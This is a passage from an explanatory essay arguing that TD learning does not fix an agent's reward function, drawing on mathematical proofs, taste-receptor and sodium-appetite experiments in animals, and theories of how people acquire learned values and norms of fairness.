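This is the formula for the TD error with zero in place of δ, written for all the states at once. For each state, the term PV gives the average value of whatever state comes next. Moving that term to the other side gives

r = V − γPV = (I − γP)V

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves V unchanged. Now choose any numbers at all for V. The right-hand side can always be worked out, and the result is a reward function for which those numbers are the correct value estimates. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this equation to show that value functions and reward functions of this kind correspond one to one.

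Only one set of estimates can fit a given set of rewards. Suppose V and W both fit, and let D = V − W. Subtracting one equation from the other gives D = γPD. Each entry in PD is an average of entries in D, so it can't be larger in size than the largest entry in D. Because γ is below 1, every entry in γPD must then be smaller in size than the largest entry in D, unless every entry in D is zero. But γPD equals D, so every entry in D must be zero, and V and W are the same. The argument carries over to estimates for actions, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) relies on the same condition, γ < 1, to derive a unique set of action values from any bounded reward.

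A theorem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) covers behavior as well as value estimates. This matters because one could object that value estimates are only predictions, and that an agent's behavior shows what it cares about. The theorem applies to a learner that gets a small bonus for varying its actions. For any policy that gives every action at least some chance, and any set of value estimates, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal and produces those estimates.

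Counting the numbers makes the result less surprising. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy accounts for only n × (k − 1) of them, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for the value of each state.

So two learners can behave identically even though their value estimates differ in every state. This makes it hard to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior, as inverse reinforcement learning tries to do. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by watching the agent act in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. But the observer has to watch the particular agent, because knowing that it uses TD learning isn't enough to identify its rewards.

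### When the estimates converge

The equation describes where the estimates settle, and TD learning has to get them there. In the simple case where the learner stores a separate estimate for each state, mathematicians have proved that it does, under these conditions:

- The environment, the rewards and the policy follow fixed probabilities.
- The learner keeps returning to every state.
- The learning rate α shrinks over time, but not too fast. Using 1/n on the nth visit to a state is one suitable choice.
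- The rewards have a finite variance, so chance variation can average out.
- The discount factor is below 1, or every episode eventually ends.

Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives similar requirements for Q-learning, namely extremely small learning rates and unlimited experience of every state and action. None of these conditions restricts which events bring reward. The variance condition rules out some wildly unpredictable rewards, but it allows a reward for drinking juice, losing at chess or stubbing a toe.

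The proof does not fully apply to large AI systems. A neural network doesn't store a separate number for each state, so correcting one estimate usually changes others, and the network may not be able to represent some combinations of values. How it generalizes to new states also matters. These complications limit what a particular network can learn, but using TD learning doesn't by itself make them favor one kind of reward over another.

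### An example with two states

Suppose a learner always goes from state A to state B, and from B to the end of the episode. Leaving A brings no reward, and leaving B brings a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let both estimates start at 0.

The estimates change much as they did for the light and the juice. In the first episode only the step out of B produces an error, and V(B) rises to 0.5. In the second, the error on leaving A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so V(A) rises to 0.225, while V(B) rises to 0.75. Over many episodes, V(B) approaches 1 and V(A) approaches 0.9.

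If leaving B brings −1 instead, every nonzero number in the calculation changes sign. The learning rule, learning rate, discount factor and route stay the same.

| | V(A), reward +1 | V(B), reward +1 | V(A), reward −1 | V(B), reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 | −0.225 | −0.75 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | −1 |

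The difference affects behavior as soon as the learner has a choice. Suppose that at A it can either go on to B or leave with no reward. A learner that picks the option with the higher estimate will go on if B has brought +1 and leave if B has brought −1.

The environment can change the estimates too. Suppose the reward of 1 is for juice, but only half of the episodes end with juice. The average reward for leaving B is 0.5, so V(B) should settle at 0.5 and V(A) at 0.45. The estimates will settle there only if the learning rate shrinks. With α fixed at 0.5, V(B) would keep jumping halfway toward 1 after each reward and halfway toward 0 after each episode without one. Small steps average out this chance variation, as Jensen explains.

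The calculation also works in reverse. To get V(A) = 2 and V(B) = 5, a designer can set the reward for leaving B to 5 and the reward for leaving A to 2 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5. This works only if the designer can set the rewards for both steps. If only the step out of B can bring reward, V(A) will always end up at 0.9 times V(B), because A leads to B and the discount factor is 0.9.

In Jensen's larger example, a learner moves around a grid with a cliff along one edge. Falling off the cliff brings −100, reaching the goal brings +50, and every other step brings −1. The learner eventually finds the shortest safe route to the goal. If a programmer swapped the rewards for the cliff and the goal, the best policy would be to walk off the cliff as soon as possible. The value of each square also depends on how the learner behaves. Squares near the cliff have low values when the learner moves at random, even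 if the goal is close, because it often falls, but the same squares have high values when it follows the best route.

### Playing to lose

Reversing AlphaZero's rewards can lead it to learn different skills. Byrnes argues that if the usual rewards make it superhuman at the board game Reversi (Othello), the reversed ones would make it superhuman at "Anti-Reversi", which is effectively a different game.

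The change is greater than in the two-state example, where the second set of estimates was the first with the signs reversed. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, so after the swap both sides would be trying to lose, and each would have to force the other to win. Good moves for doing that are not just the bad moves of ordinary Reversi, so the program would visit different positions and learn different tactics.

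In this thought experiment, someone who knew only how AlphaZero learns could not tell which of the two games it would end up playing well. This holds even though AlphaZero is not a pure case of TD learning, since it corrects its predictions using the final result of each game.

Something similar may happen inside a single brain. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes proposes that the brain contains many learning loops that use dopamine in different ways. Some learn from obvious rewards and punishments, such as tasty food and electric shocks. Others do reinforcement learning with a narrower reward function suited to one subsystem. A third type learns when to produce a particular response, such as a flinch, and doesn't do reinforcement learning at all. If this hypothesis is right, knowing that a brain region learns from dopamine isn't enough to know what it is learning to do.

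### How independent are the levels?

The argument so far assumes that the algorithm and the reward function can vary separately. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) gives this some support. In it, Marr described the levels as "nearly independent". He counted four at that stage because he separated the mechanisms from the hardware that realizes them. The problem generally determines the nature of the computation, and the available hardware determines the mechanisms, but the choice of algorithm depends on both.

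That last point means the levels are not fully independent. *Computational Psychiatry*, an article on mathematical approaches to mental illness, stresses that constraints at one level have consequences at the others. For example, some calculations would be so laborious for neurons that the brain has to approximate them. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir consider a view on which the computational and physical descriptions are separate and each is complete in its own way. Even on that view, a brain can only run algorithms that its physical structure can support. Niv and Langdon, however, think reinforcement learning research will gain more from using each level as a source of ideas for the others than from focusing on these mutual constraints.

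TD learning needs a reward signal, so something in the learner or its surroundings has to detect the rewarding event and turn it into a number. Byrnes's example of undetected lies and Turner's argument about learned concepts both concern this requirement. Limits on detection narrow the range of reward functions a real system can have, which bears directly on values. But these limits depend on the system's sensors and wiring, which can differ greatly between two systems with the same learning rule.

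An animal's learning rule and reward function may also have evolved to work together, since the intermediate rewards that Marblestone describes help the animal only if its learning rule can use them. A biologist might therefore be able to infer something about what an animal finds rewarding from how it learns. That inference relies on the shared evolutionary history of the two, and an AI developer can use the learning rule without the evolved rewards.

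*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that Hamrick and Mohamed apply the levels to the process that trains a network, but that researchers can also apply them to the trained network itself. They then have to interpret the network to discover what it computes and by what internal steps. This distinction matters here because the match is in the training process, while values belong to the agent that training produces. The two versions of AlphaZero, for example, would need different descriptions at the computational level even though the same procedure trained them both.

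The argument about values depends only on the claim that using TD learning doesn't determine the reward function. The proof establishes this without relying on Marr's levels, so they don't have to be fully independent. The learning rule may also influence which values form once the rewards are in place. The factor of 0.9 between V(A) and V(B) shows that the rule has some effect on value estimates.

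## How much of what animals value is set by innate reward circuitry?

TD learning can work with any reward function, but each animal is born with a particular one. If innate circuitry supplies that function, changing what triggers a reward should change what the animal seeks, even without altering the parts of the brain that learn. Researchers have tested this most directly with taste, because they know which cells on the tongue detect which substances and can alter those cells without altering the brain.

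### Changing what tastes good

Mammals detect sweetness mainly with a taste receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, on cells in the mouth. Mice could like sugar because of the receptor itself or because of the cell that carries it. A patent application on uspto.report describes how taste researchers tested these possibilities separately by putting an unrelated receptor into the sweet-sensing cells of mice.

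The new receptor was a modified opioid receptor that only a synthetic drug can activate, in this case spiradoline, which mice normally can't taste. The cells made the receptor only when the mice received the antibiotic doxycycline, so the researchers could test the same animals before and after. The mice were indifferent to spiradoline before they had the receptor and strongly attracted to it afterward, even at billionths of a mole per liter. Ordinary mice that received doxycycline remained indifferent, which rules out the antibiotic as the cause. These mice had the same chance to swallow spiradoline, so a drug effect on the brain is also an unlikely explanation. All the groups responded normally to table sugar.

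The same researchers replaced the T1R2 gene in other mice with the human version. These mice became attracted to aspartame and to the sweet proteins thaumatin and monellin. Rodents ordinarily show no preference for these substances, even at 100 times the concentrations that taste sweet to people. The mice still ignored another sweetener, neohesperidin dihydrochalcone, probably because their receptor was only half human. In tests on cells in a dish, the cells responded to this sweetener only when both halves of the receptor were human.

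In 2005 the group reported the opposite swap, using a substance that people find bitter. Mice are largely indifferent to phenyl-β-D-glucopyranoside because they lack a suitable receptor. Mice given the human receptor in their bitter-sensing cells avoided the substance, while mice given the receptor in their sweet-sensing cells strongly preferred the substance to water. Mice given the opioid receptor in their bitter-sensing cells also avoided spiradoline.

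| Cells with the added receptor | Response to spiradoline | Response to phenyl-β-D-glucopyranoside |
|---|---|---|
| None | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Sweet-sensing cells | Attracted | Attracted |
| Bitter-sensing cells | Repelled | Repelled |

Whether the mice were attracted to the substance or avoided it therefore depended on which cells it activated. Mice in both of the lower rows could detect it, so perception alone can't explain why the two groups responded differently.

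Another experiment from 2005 tested whether mice need experience to dislike bitterness. The researchers bred mice without an enzyme that taste cells need to pass on their signals, so the mice couldn't taste bitterness. In one line of mice, they restored the enzyme to the bitter-sensing cells only in adulthood. These mice then avoided bitter substances as normal mice do, although they had grown up without the taste. The connection between these cells and avoidance must therefore develop without any experience of bitter taste.

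These experiments changed the animals' reward function at the first step, in the mouth, and there is no reason to think they altered how the mice learn. But the experiments measured drinking, so they show an immediate preference, not lasting pursuit.

Sugar is also rewarding for reasons other than sweetness. Mice without working sweet receptors seemed to learn to identify very strong sugar solutions if they could drink them for 48 hours at a time. The researchers suspected that the mice recognized the sugar by texture or smell, but that would not explain why they came to prefer it. Some effect of the sugar after swallowing probably rewarded them. To avoid this complication, the researchers also ran five-second trials, which leave little time for digestion or learning to influence the result.

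### Why cats ignore sugar

Evolution has made a similar change in cats. They are indifferent to sugar, although they like some amino acids and generally avoid things that taste bitter or very sour to people. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, found that the cat's T1R3 gene looks normal but its T1R2 gene is broken because a stretch of 247 DNA letters is missing. The loss shifts how cells read the rest of the gene, so they soon reach a "stop" signal and would make only a fragment of the protein. The team found no sign that cats make even the fragment. They tested the cats' taste tissue with more than 70 primers, short pieces of DNA that can pick out a gene's active copies, and found no active copies of T1R2.

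The first DNA came from one cat, so Li and colleagues checked six more cats, a tiger and a cheetah, and found the same deletion in all eight. Tigers and cheetahs don't prefer sweetened water either. Dogs love sweet things, and their version of the gene appears normal.

Li and colleagues could not tell whether cats' ancestors lost the gene before or after they stopped eating plants. If they had already stopped, losing the gene may not have harmed them, and the loss would not explain why they became carnivores. It would still help to explain why cats today ignore sugar water. Cats are also less informative than the altered mice in one respect, because they probably can't taste sugar at all, so their indifference doesn't separate the reward from the sensation.

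Other species fit the pattern imperfectly. *A Matter of Taste*, a review of lost taste genes in vertebrates, reports that several lineages of carnivores lost this gene independently, apparently because they specialized in meat. Ferrets and Canadian otters also eat meat, but they still have an intact copy. Birds in general seem to have lost the T1R2 gene, but *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* describes how hummingbirds, which live mainly on nectar, came to detect sugar with a receptor that had previously detected amino acids.

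### When a bad taste becomes a good one

An animal's needs also affect what it finds rewarding. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed how quickly this can happen. They taught rats to expect water about as salty as the Dead Sea in their mouths soon after a metal lever appeared. The rats found the water disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. Robinson and Berridge then depleted the rats' sodium, a state the animals had never been in before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went to it at once and gnawed on it, although water that salty had always tasted unpleasant to them.

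Sodium suits this kind of test because laboratory animals almost never run short of it. Experimenters can therefore create an appetite that is new to the animal, according to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. This appetite affects more than whether rats approach a lever. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that rats lacking sodium also do more of the actions that have brought them salt, even the first time they are deprived.

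Simple TD learning can't produce this result. Suppose the salty water was worth −1 during training, so the value estimate for the lever settled at −1. TD learning changes an estimate only after an error, and the rats had not tasted the water since losing their sodium. When the lever reappeared, its estimate would still be −1, so it should still have repelled them. If the water were now worth +1 and the learning rate were 0.5, the first taste would raise the estimate to 0, and the lever would become attractive only after the second taste.

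Adding sodium levels to the description of the state doesn't solve the problem. The rat would then need a separate estimate for "lever, while short of sodium", and it has no experience to learn one from. If it generalized from its experience of the lever in normal conditions, the estimate would be negative. General excitement doesn't help either, because it would only multiply the estimate by a positive number, and −1 would stay negative.

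The "reward bases" model changes TD learning so that the estimate can switch immediately. It divides reward into components, such as salt and sweetness, and learns a separate value estimate for each. Every component has its own TD error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

Here rᵢ is the amount of component i that the animal has just received, and Vᵢ is the amount it expects from now on, with later amounts discounted as before. The animal's current needs set a weight, mᵢ, for each component, and the overall value of a state is the weighted sum:

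V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

For the rats, the lever predicts one unit of salt and no sweetness. When the body has enough sodium, the weight on salt might be −1, which makes the lever worth −1. When sodium runs low, the weight might rise to +1, and the lever is immediately worth +1. The rat doesn't need to relearn anything, because it still predicts the same amount of salt.

The weighted sum gives correct estimates because value is linear in reward. The equation r = (I − γP)V from the proof about TD learning holds for each component separately, so multiplying each component's equation by its weight and adding them up gives the same equation for total reward and total value. This is exact only while the animal keeps choosing actions in the same way. A rat that starts to seek salt will behave differently, so some of the estimates it formed while avoiding salt will need correcting. The model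 also can only revalue components that the animal was already tracking separately.

Robinson and Berridge's result doesn't show that rats use reward bases, because a rat could instead remember that the lever leads to salt and judge salt each time by its current needs. This is plausible, since the rats in Sharpe and colleagues' experiments did learn which event followed which. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes instead that the body's current state changes how strongly a learned cue attracts the animal when it encounters the cue. All these explanations include a reward function that depends on the body's state.

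Recordings from dopamine neurons support this. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salty water, activity in the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area fell below its usual rate. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced peaks in activity larger than those the researchers had seen with sugar. The researchers know of no other food that can change from a punishment into a reward this way. Changes in degree are common, though. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that food is more pleasant when we are hungry and warmth when we are cold.

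Some animals have the separate dopamine signals that a model like reward bases would need. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which respond to different combinations of features of the fly's internal state. Each kind signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, a learning center in the fly's brain. The fly's brain clearly does not depend on one reward signal for everything, though this doesn't mean that each compartment computes a TD error.

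### Company, mating and song

Social life also involves innate circuits. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus involved in something like loneliness. Isolation puts a mouse into an unpleasant state that makes it seek company and interact more when it meets other mice. Like the need for salt, the need for company seems to grow stronger when it goes unmet. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of neurons in the hypothalamus that combine the animal's sexual drive with information about physical contact to control when it mates.

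These circuits could influence behavior without being the source of the motivation, and activating their cells helps show whether they are. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in these deep regions produced thirst, itching, nausea or the experience of social isolation. This is good evidence that some social motives have dedicated circuitry. It is weaker evidence about what a mouse values in its companions, because a mouse may seek company to avoid the unpleasantness of being alone, without caring how the other mouse is doing.

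Songbirds show how an innate reward can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird listens to an older tutor, remembers the song and then practices it thousands of times. Marblestone describes dopamine neurons in the bird's brain that signal whether a note came out closer to the tutor's version or further from it. The bird needs no food or other outside reward to learn. The signals are strong when the bird practices alone, but the same circuits suppress them when it sings to a mate, so it performs the song in its current form.

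A songbird's genome can supply a drive to copy a tutor and the means to compare the bird's own notes with its memory of the tutor's song. It can't contain the song itself, which the bird has to hear from the tutor. Two birds with identical innate circuitry but different tutors would therefore work toward different songs.

### What the cell atlases show

In 2023 researchers published the first molecular atlases of the entire mouse brain. They sorted millions of cells by which genes were active in each and identified thousands of types. Chen and Macosko report that deep regions, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, had the greatest variety. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied, and Richard Masland had estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types. But different areas of the cortex consist largely of the same types in somewhat different proportions,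 whereas most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own.

Chen and Macosko explain this with Byrnes's division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. A general-purpose learner can grow by adding copies of the same units, much as engineers enlarge a neural network. The human cortex has doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee cortex in about 6 million years, and on this view it could do so without a matching increase in the number of cell types. Innate drives and reflexes each solve a different problem, so they need specialized circuits. Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as the animal's reward function.

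The atlases support part of this account by suggesting that the genome specifies far more detail in the hypothalamus and brainstem than in the cortex, as we would expect if innate motives came mainly from those regions. But the same regions also control breathing, sleep and body temperature. Chen and Macosko's own example of their complexity is swallowing, which requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles in the right order and keep food out of the airway. Much of the detail may exist for tasks like these.

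A list of cell types also can't be read as a list of drives. The types differ in which genes are active. A single drive might use many types, and one type might contribute to several drives, so even a region with an enormous number of types could produce only a few rewards. Cell-type variety also doesn't match the steering subsystem exactly, since Chen and Macosko include the thalamus among the most varied regions but leave it out of their steering subsystem. The atlases are useful evidence about where the brain keeps its innate specifications, but to find out what an animal wants, researchers still have to activate or silence the cells and watch what the animal does.

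Innate drives can also change during an animal's life. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social rank can all alter the relative strength of these drives. They compare this to updating the variables in a program whose rules stay the same.

### Why evolved rewards differ from fitness

As Marblestone pointed out, rewards for survival and reproduction would come too late for an animal to learn from. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, 2009) makes this idea precise by separating fitness, which measures the success of a whole life, from reward, the signal the animal learns from while it is alive.

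Their definition of the best reward function starts with a particular learner, a range of environments it might be born into and a measure of fitness. Take any candidate reward function, R, and let the learner spend its life in one of these environments, learning from R. Call everything that happens in that life h, and its fitness F(h). The best reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness over many such lives:

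R* = the R that maximizes E[F(h)]

If the candidate reward functions include fitness itself, the best of them can't do worse than rewarding fitness directly. Singh and colleagues used computer searches to find out whether it could do better. In one simulation, fitness depended only on how much of its life the agent spent free of hunger, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The best reward functions also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, even though drinking contributed to fitness only by making it possible to eat.

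An agent with unlimited time might learn the value of water from its effects on hunger. An agent with a short life has less time to discover this connection, so it benefits from a separate reward for drinking. The best reward function therefore depends on where an animal lives, how it learns, and how long it has to learn.

The simulations show that natural selection could favor rewarding things other than fitness, but not that it has found the best reward function for any real species. Selection also adapts animals to past environments. Chen and Macosko point to people's appetite for calorie-rich food, which helped their ancestors and now contributes to obesity. The learning parts of the brain can work properly and still make a person very good at finding unhealthy food.

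### From appetites to moral values

The experiments give strong evidence that innate circuitry determines much of what an animal finds attractive or unpleasant, at least for taste and bodily needs. The evidence for social motives is good but narrower. It covers wanting company, mating and copying a song, mostly in mice and birds, and none of the experiments tested whether an animal cares about fairness or honesty.

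Chen and Macosko believe that compassion and curiosity are also innate drives and that the steering subsystem encodes them. Their closest human evidence comes from case studies of people whose midbrain or hypothalamus was stimulated. Some felt despair or shame, and one case involved extreme generosity. These cases suggest that deep brain regions can trigger emotions that matter a great deal in moral life. But there are few such cases, and stimulating a region can affect others connected to it, so the emotion may not originate there.

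Shame also has to be about something. Depending on where they grew up, people are ashamed of cowardice, poverty or eating the wrong food, and no known circuit in the hypothalamus distinguishes among these. An innate capacity for shame could help explain why people care what others think at all, but learning would still have to explain most of the content of their moral values.

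## How do people come to value things that no innate reward specifies?

People can care intensely about justice, a mathematical proof or a football club, though the genome specifies none of these. A fan who crosses the country to watch a losing team may partly want company, which mice also seek, but that doesn't fully explain the trip, because the fan could find company closer to home.

Many people want money only as a means to what it buys. Ends are harder to explain, because people want them even if nothing further comes of them. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) argues that people acquire new ends in at least two ways. Something neutral can become valuable because it has repeatedly come before something rewarding, or a person can start to want something after seeing someone else pursue it.

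### When a means becomes an end

Psychologists call the first process conditioned reinforcement. In the usual experiment, rats learn that a light comes before food. Later they get a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food, and they press it repeatedly. This doesn't show that the rats value the light for its own sake, because they may expect food to follow.

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues tested this possibility in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* (2005). As Rigoli describes the experiment, rats first learned that a cue meant sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick, so that the rats would no longer want it. Finally, the rats could press a lever that produced only the cue. If they had wanted the cue only as a step toward the sugar water, they would have had no reason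 to press the lever. They pressed it anyway, which suggests that they had come to value the cue for itself.

TD learning can explain this. Suppose the sugar is worth 1 at first, so the value estimate for the cue rises to about 1. The sickness makes the sugar unattractive, but the cue is absent at the time, so no prediction error lowers its estimate. When the lever later produces the cue, the current value estimate jumps from about 0 to 1, and this positive error reinforces the press much as a reward would.

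Rigoli further proposes that such estimates become part of the reward function that people use when they plan. Rigoli considers it too strict to say that a value estimate is by definition not a reward, because that would rule out in advance any learning of the reward function. Whether we call the cue's value a reward matters little for the rats, since the cue attracted them even when the sugar did not.

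This result seems to conflict with the salt experiment, in which rats changed their response to a lever as soon as their bodies ran short of sodium. But a cue may have two kinds of value, one as a sign of a particular food and one of its own. Rigoli cites work by Robert Rescorla in which animals learned that a visual cue signaled food, and then that a tone signaled the visual cue. After the food lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone, which had never been paired with food. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports a similar result in 48 rats. Making the sugar unpleasant reduced the rats' visits to the place where it arrived, but not their attraction to the cue.

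Unpleasant experiences can create ends too. Rats avoid a lever that produces a cue they associate with electric shock, and they seek a cue that means no shock is coming. Rigoli suggests that the prediction error may determine which kind of end forms. A cue becomes attractive if it signals something better than expected and aversive if it signals something worse.

The evidence that rats value a cue for itself has weaknesses. *Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats* (Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger, 2010) reports a similar test in which the cue was three seconds of darkness and the reward was food pellets. Lithium chloride sharply reduced how many pellets the rats ate, but it did not significantly reduce how often they pressed for darkness (p = 0.11). A test with only 27 rats doesn't rule out a moderate reduction, so part of their interest in the cue may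 still have depended on the food.

Gerdjikov and colleagues also consider whether the rats pressed out of habit, without regard to the result. The rats pressed the lever that produced darkness much more than a lever that did nothing, so the darkness must have reinforced the pressing to some degree. But darkness could reinforce a habit without being a goal, and the experiment can't show whether the rats were acting from habit or seeking darkness.

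Conditioned reinforcers also fade. Each time the cue appears and nothing follows, TD learning lowers its estimate of the cue's value by a fraction α. With α at 0.1, the estimate falls to about 12 percent of its original value after 20 such trials. Human commitments often last much longer. Occasional approval from other people might maintain them, or they might weaken only in the setting where the reward stopped. Animals that have stopped responding to a cue in one chamber often respond again in another, though Rigoli notes that nobody has tested whether acquired ends recover this way.

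An idea such as justice is also far more abstract than a light. Rigoli imagines someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents. The person might generalize and start to value respect for tradition itself, even in situations where nobody has ever rewarded it. Abstract values could plausibly form this way, but this is speculation, as Rigoli says.

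### Wanting what others want

The second process, which Rigoli calls imitative incentive learning, requires no reward for the learner. The best evidence comes from a 2008 experiment by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, getting a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve the children's performance. They then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children were doing to earn them. Afterward, the discs did improve their performance.

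Most other studies of imitation don't show whether the observer has come to value something new for its own sake. In Albert Bandura's experiments, children who saw an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. They might have wanted to damage the doll, but they might also have been copying movements automatically or trying to bond with the adult. In another study, people were more likely to choose a picture after seeing someone else choose it. Since the pictures led to money, they may only have learned which one paid better.

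The discs had never led to anything else the children wanted, so Rigoli concludes that the children had come to value them for their own sake. This is probably the simplest explanation, but the children may have guessed that the discs were useful for something, or may have disliked being left out. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the children still wanted the discs after being shown that they were useless and that nobody else wanted them anymore.

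"Goal contagion", in which people pursue a goal more after they see someone else pursue it, raises a similar difficulty. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, take it as a sign that people get many of their goals from others. But in one of the main experiments, reading about a person who was trying to earn money affected only those who already cared about money. Rigoli therefore thinks goal contagion activates existing goals and doesn't show that people acquire new ones.

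If people do copy ends, the tendency to copy is probably innate even though the ends are not. Young songbirds similarly inherit a drive to copy a tutor's song but not the song itself.

### What is reward in a human being?

Whether these learned ends belong to the reward function depends on what "reward" means in a person. The simplest answer is that reward consists of innate signals set off by things such as rich food, sex and injury. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) calls this view nativism. On this view, everything else has value only because it predicts these signals. Nativism fits the standard account of dopamine well, since TD learning needs a simple, stable signal to learn from.

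The main objection to the nativist view is that it gives a strange picture of what people want. Science and love would be ways of getting more innate reward, and the best possible life might consist of pressing a button that produced the reward signal directly. Most people don't want to live like that. De Font-Reaulx points out that we regard compulsive scrolling through bad news as a problem, and can sometimes resist it when we think about it. A nativist can answer, as shard theory does, that reward shapes what people want without being what they want. That seems right, but it means that people value things other than innate reward.

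The second account identifies reward with progress toward a person's goals, including learned ones. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from the way the body regulates itself. The body has a desired level of water, food and warmth, called a setpoint, and an event is rewarding if it brings the body closer to these levels. If x is the present state, x′ the state after an action and x* the setpoint, then

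reward = distance(x, x*) − distance(x′, x*)

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food, so its distance from the setpoint is √(3² + 4²) = 5. One unit of water would reduce the distance to about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. One unit of food would reduce it to about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76, so the animal should eat first. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn additional setpoints, such as a desired level of financial security or moral worth. Someone who falls short of their own moral standards would then find making amends rewarding, much as a thirsty person finds drinking rewarding.

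Goals affect what people find rewarding. Molinaro and Collins point out that a marathon runner's satisfaction depends on their target time. They also describe experiments in which people used a new, meaningless outcome as a learning signal as soon as it fitted their current goal. Innate circuitry could hardly have specified that outcome in advance.

But if people learn new goals because doing so is rewarding, and reward depends on the goals they already have, then this account still has to explain where the first goals come from. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that their theory can become circular, and suggest that the circularity might help explain habits and addiction. They trace the value of some goals to innate needs. For example, a person may decide to become a doctor for the salary and the comforts it can buy. This avoids the circularity for those goals, but brings the theory closer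 to nativism.

De Font-Reaulx proposes a third account, in which reward signals are evidence about what is worth pursuing. This is comparable to vision, where the brain uses light on the retina to estimate the distance to a chair, not the activity of the retina. Likewise, the pleasure of a donut is evidence that eating it is worthwhile, but other evidence can outweigh it, so someone may want the donut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. A button that produced pleasure directly would be like an optical illusion, and a person who knew how it worked could discount the signal.

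TD learning needs very little change to fit this idea. The signal o takes the place of the reward r:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[o + γV(s′) − V(s)]

If the signal is correct on average, the estimates still converge on the right values in the simple case where the learner stores a separate estimate for each state. If donuts are really worth 1 and the signal is sometimes 0.5 and sometimes 1.5, the errors average out. Systematic errors don't, so a person whose real goal is healthy eating but whose signals respond to sugar will learn the wrong values however many meals they eat.

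An obvious objection is that it is unclear what the signals are evidence of. De Font-Reaulx answers that they are evidence of "basic value", defined by its role in the mind as whatever quantity the mind tries to estimate and increase. This quantity need not exist outside the mind. For example, a man called Kurt could organize his life around holiness, and we could explain what he does even if nothing is really holy. The theory therefore doesn't require objective values, but this definition doesn't explain what makes Kurt's evidence point to holiness in the first place, or how he could discover that it was misleading.

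All three accounts can explain why the rats worked for a cue after losing interest in the sugar. A nativist can say that the rats' estimate of the cue's value was out of date, a goal theorist can say that the cue had become a goal, and de Font-Reaulx can say that the rats had not yet received evidence against the cue's value. So the experiment supports the idea that ends can be learned, but it doesn't settle what reward is. Even nativism needs learning to explain why one person loves chess and another loves gardening, which matters for the claim that values come from innate circuitry.

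### The same game in fifteen societies

People everywhere have much the same dopamine system, and presumably much the same learning rules. If these alone determined what people value, ideas of fairness should be similar around the world. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested this in 15 small-scale societies with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, and neither learns who the other is. If the second player accepts, each gets the proposed share. Otherwise, both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

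The Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, offered 26 percent of the money on average and almost never rejected an offer, however low. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered 58 percent on average. Students in industrial countries usually offer between 40 and 50 percent and often reject offers below 20 percent. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there obligates the receiver.

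Offers alone don't reveal much about values, because a selfish player will also offer more if they expect a low offer to be rejected. Rejections are better evidence, since they cost the player money and the game is played only once. They suggest that people in different societies disagree about which offers are unacceptable. Societies in which people traded more in markets and cooperated more outside the family tended to make higher offers, while an individual's age, sex and wealth explained little. This points to the social environment as the main cause, although the researchers could not assign people to societies at random.

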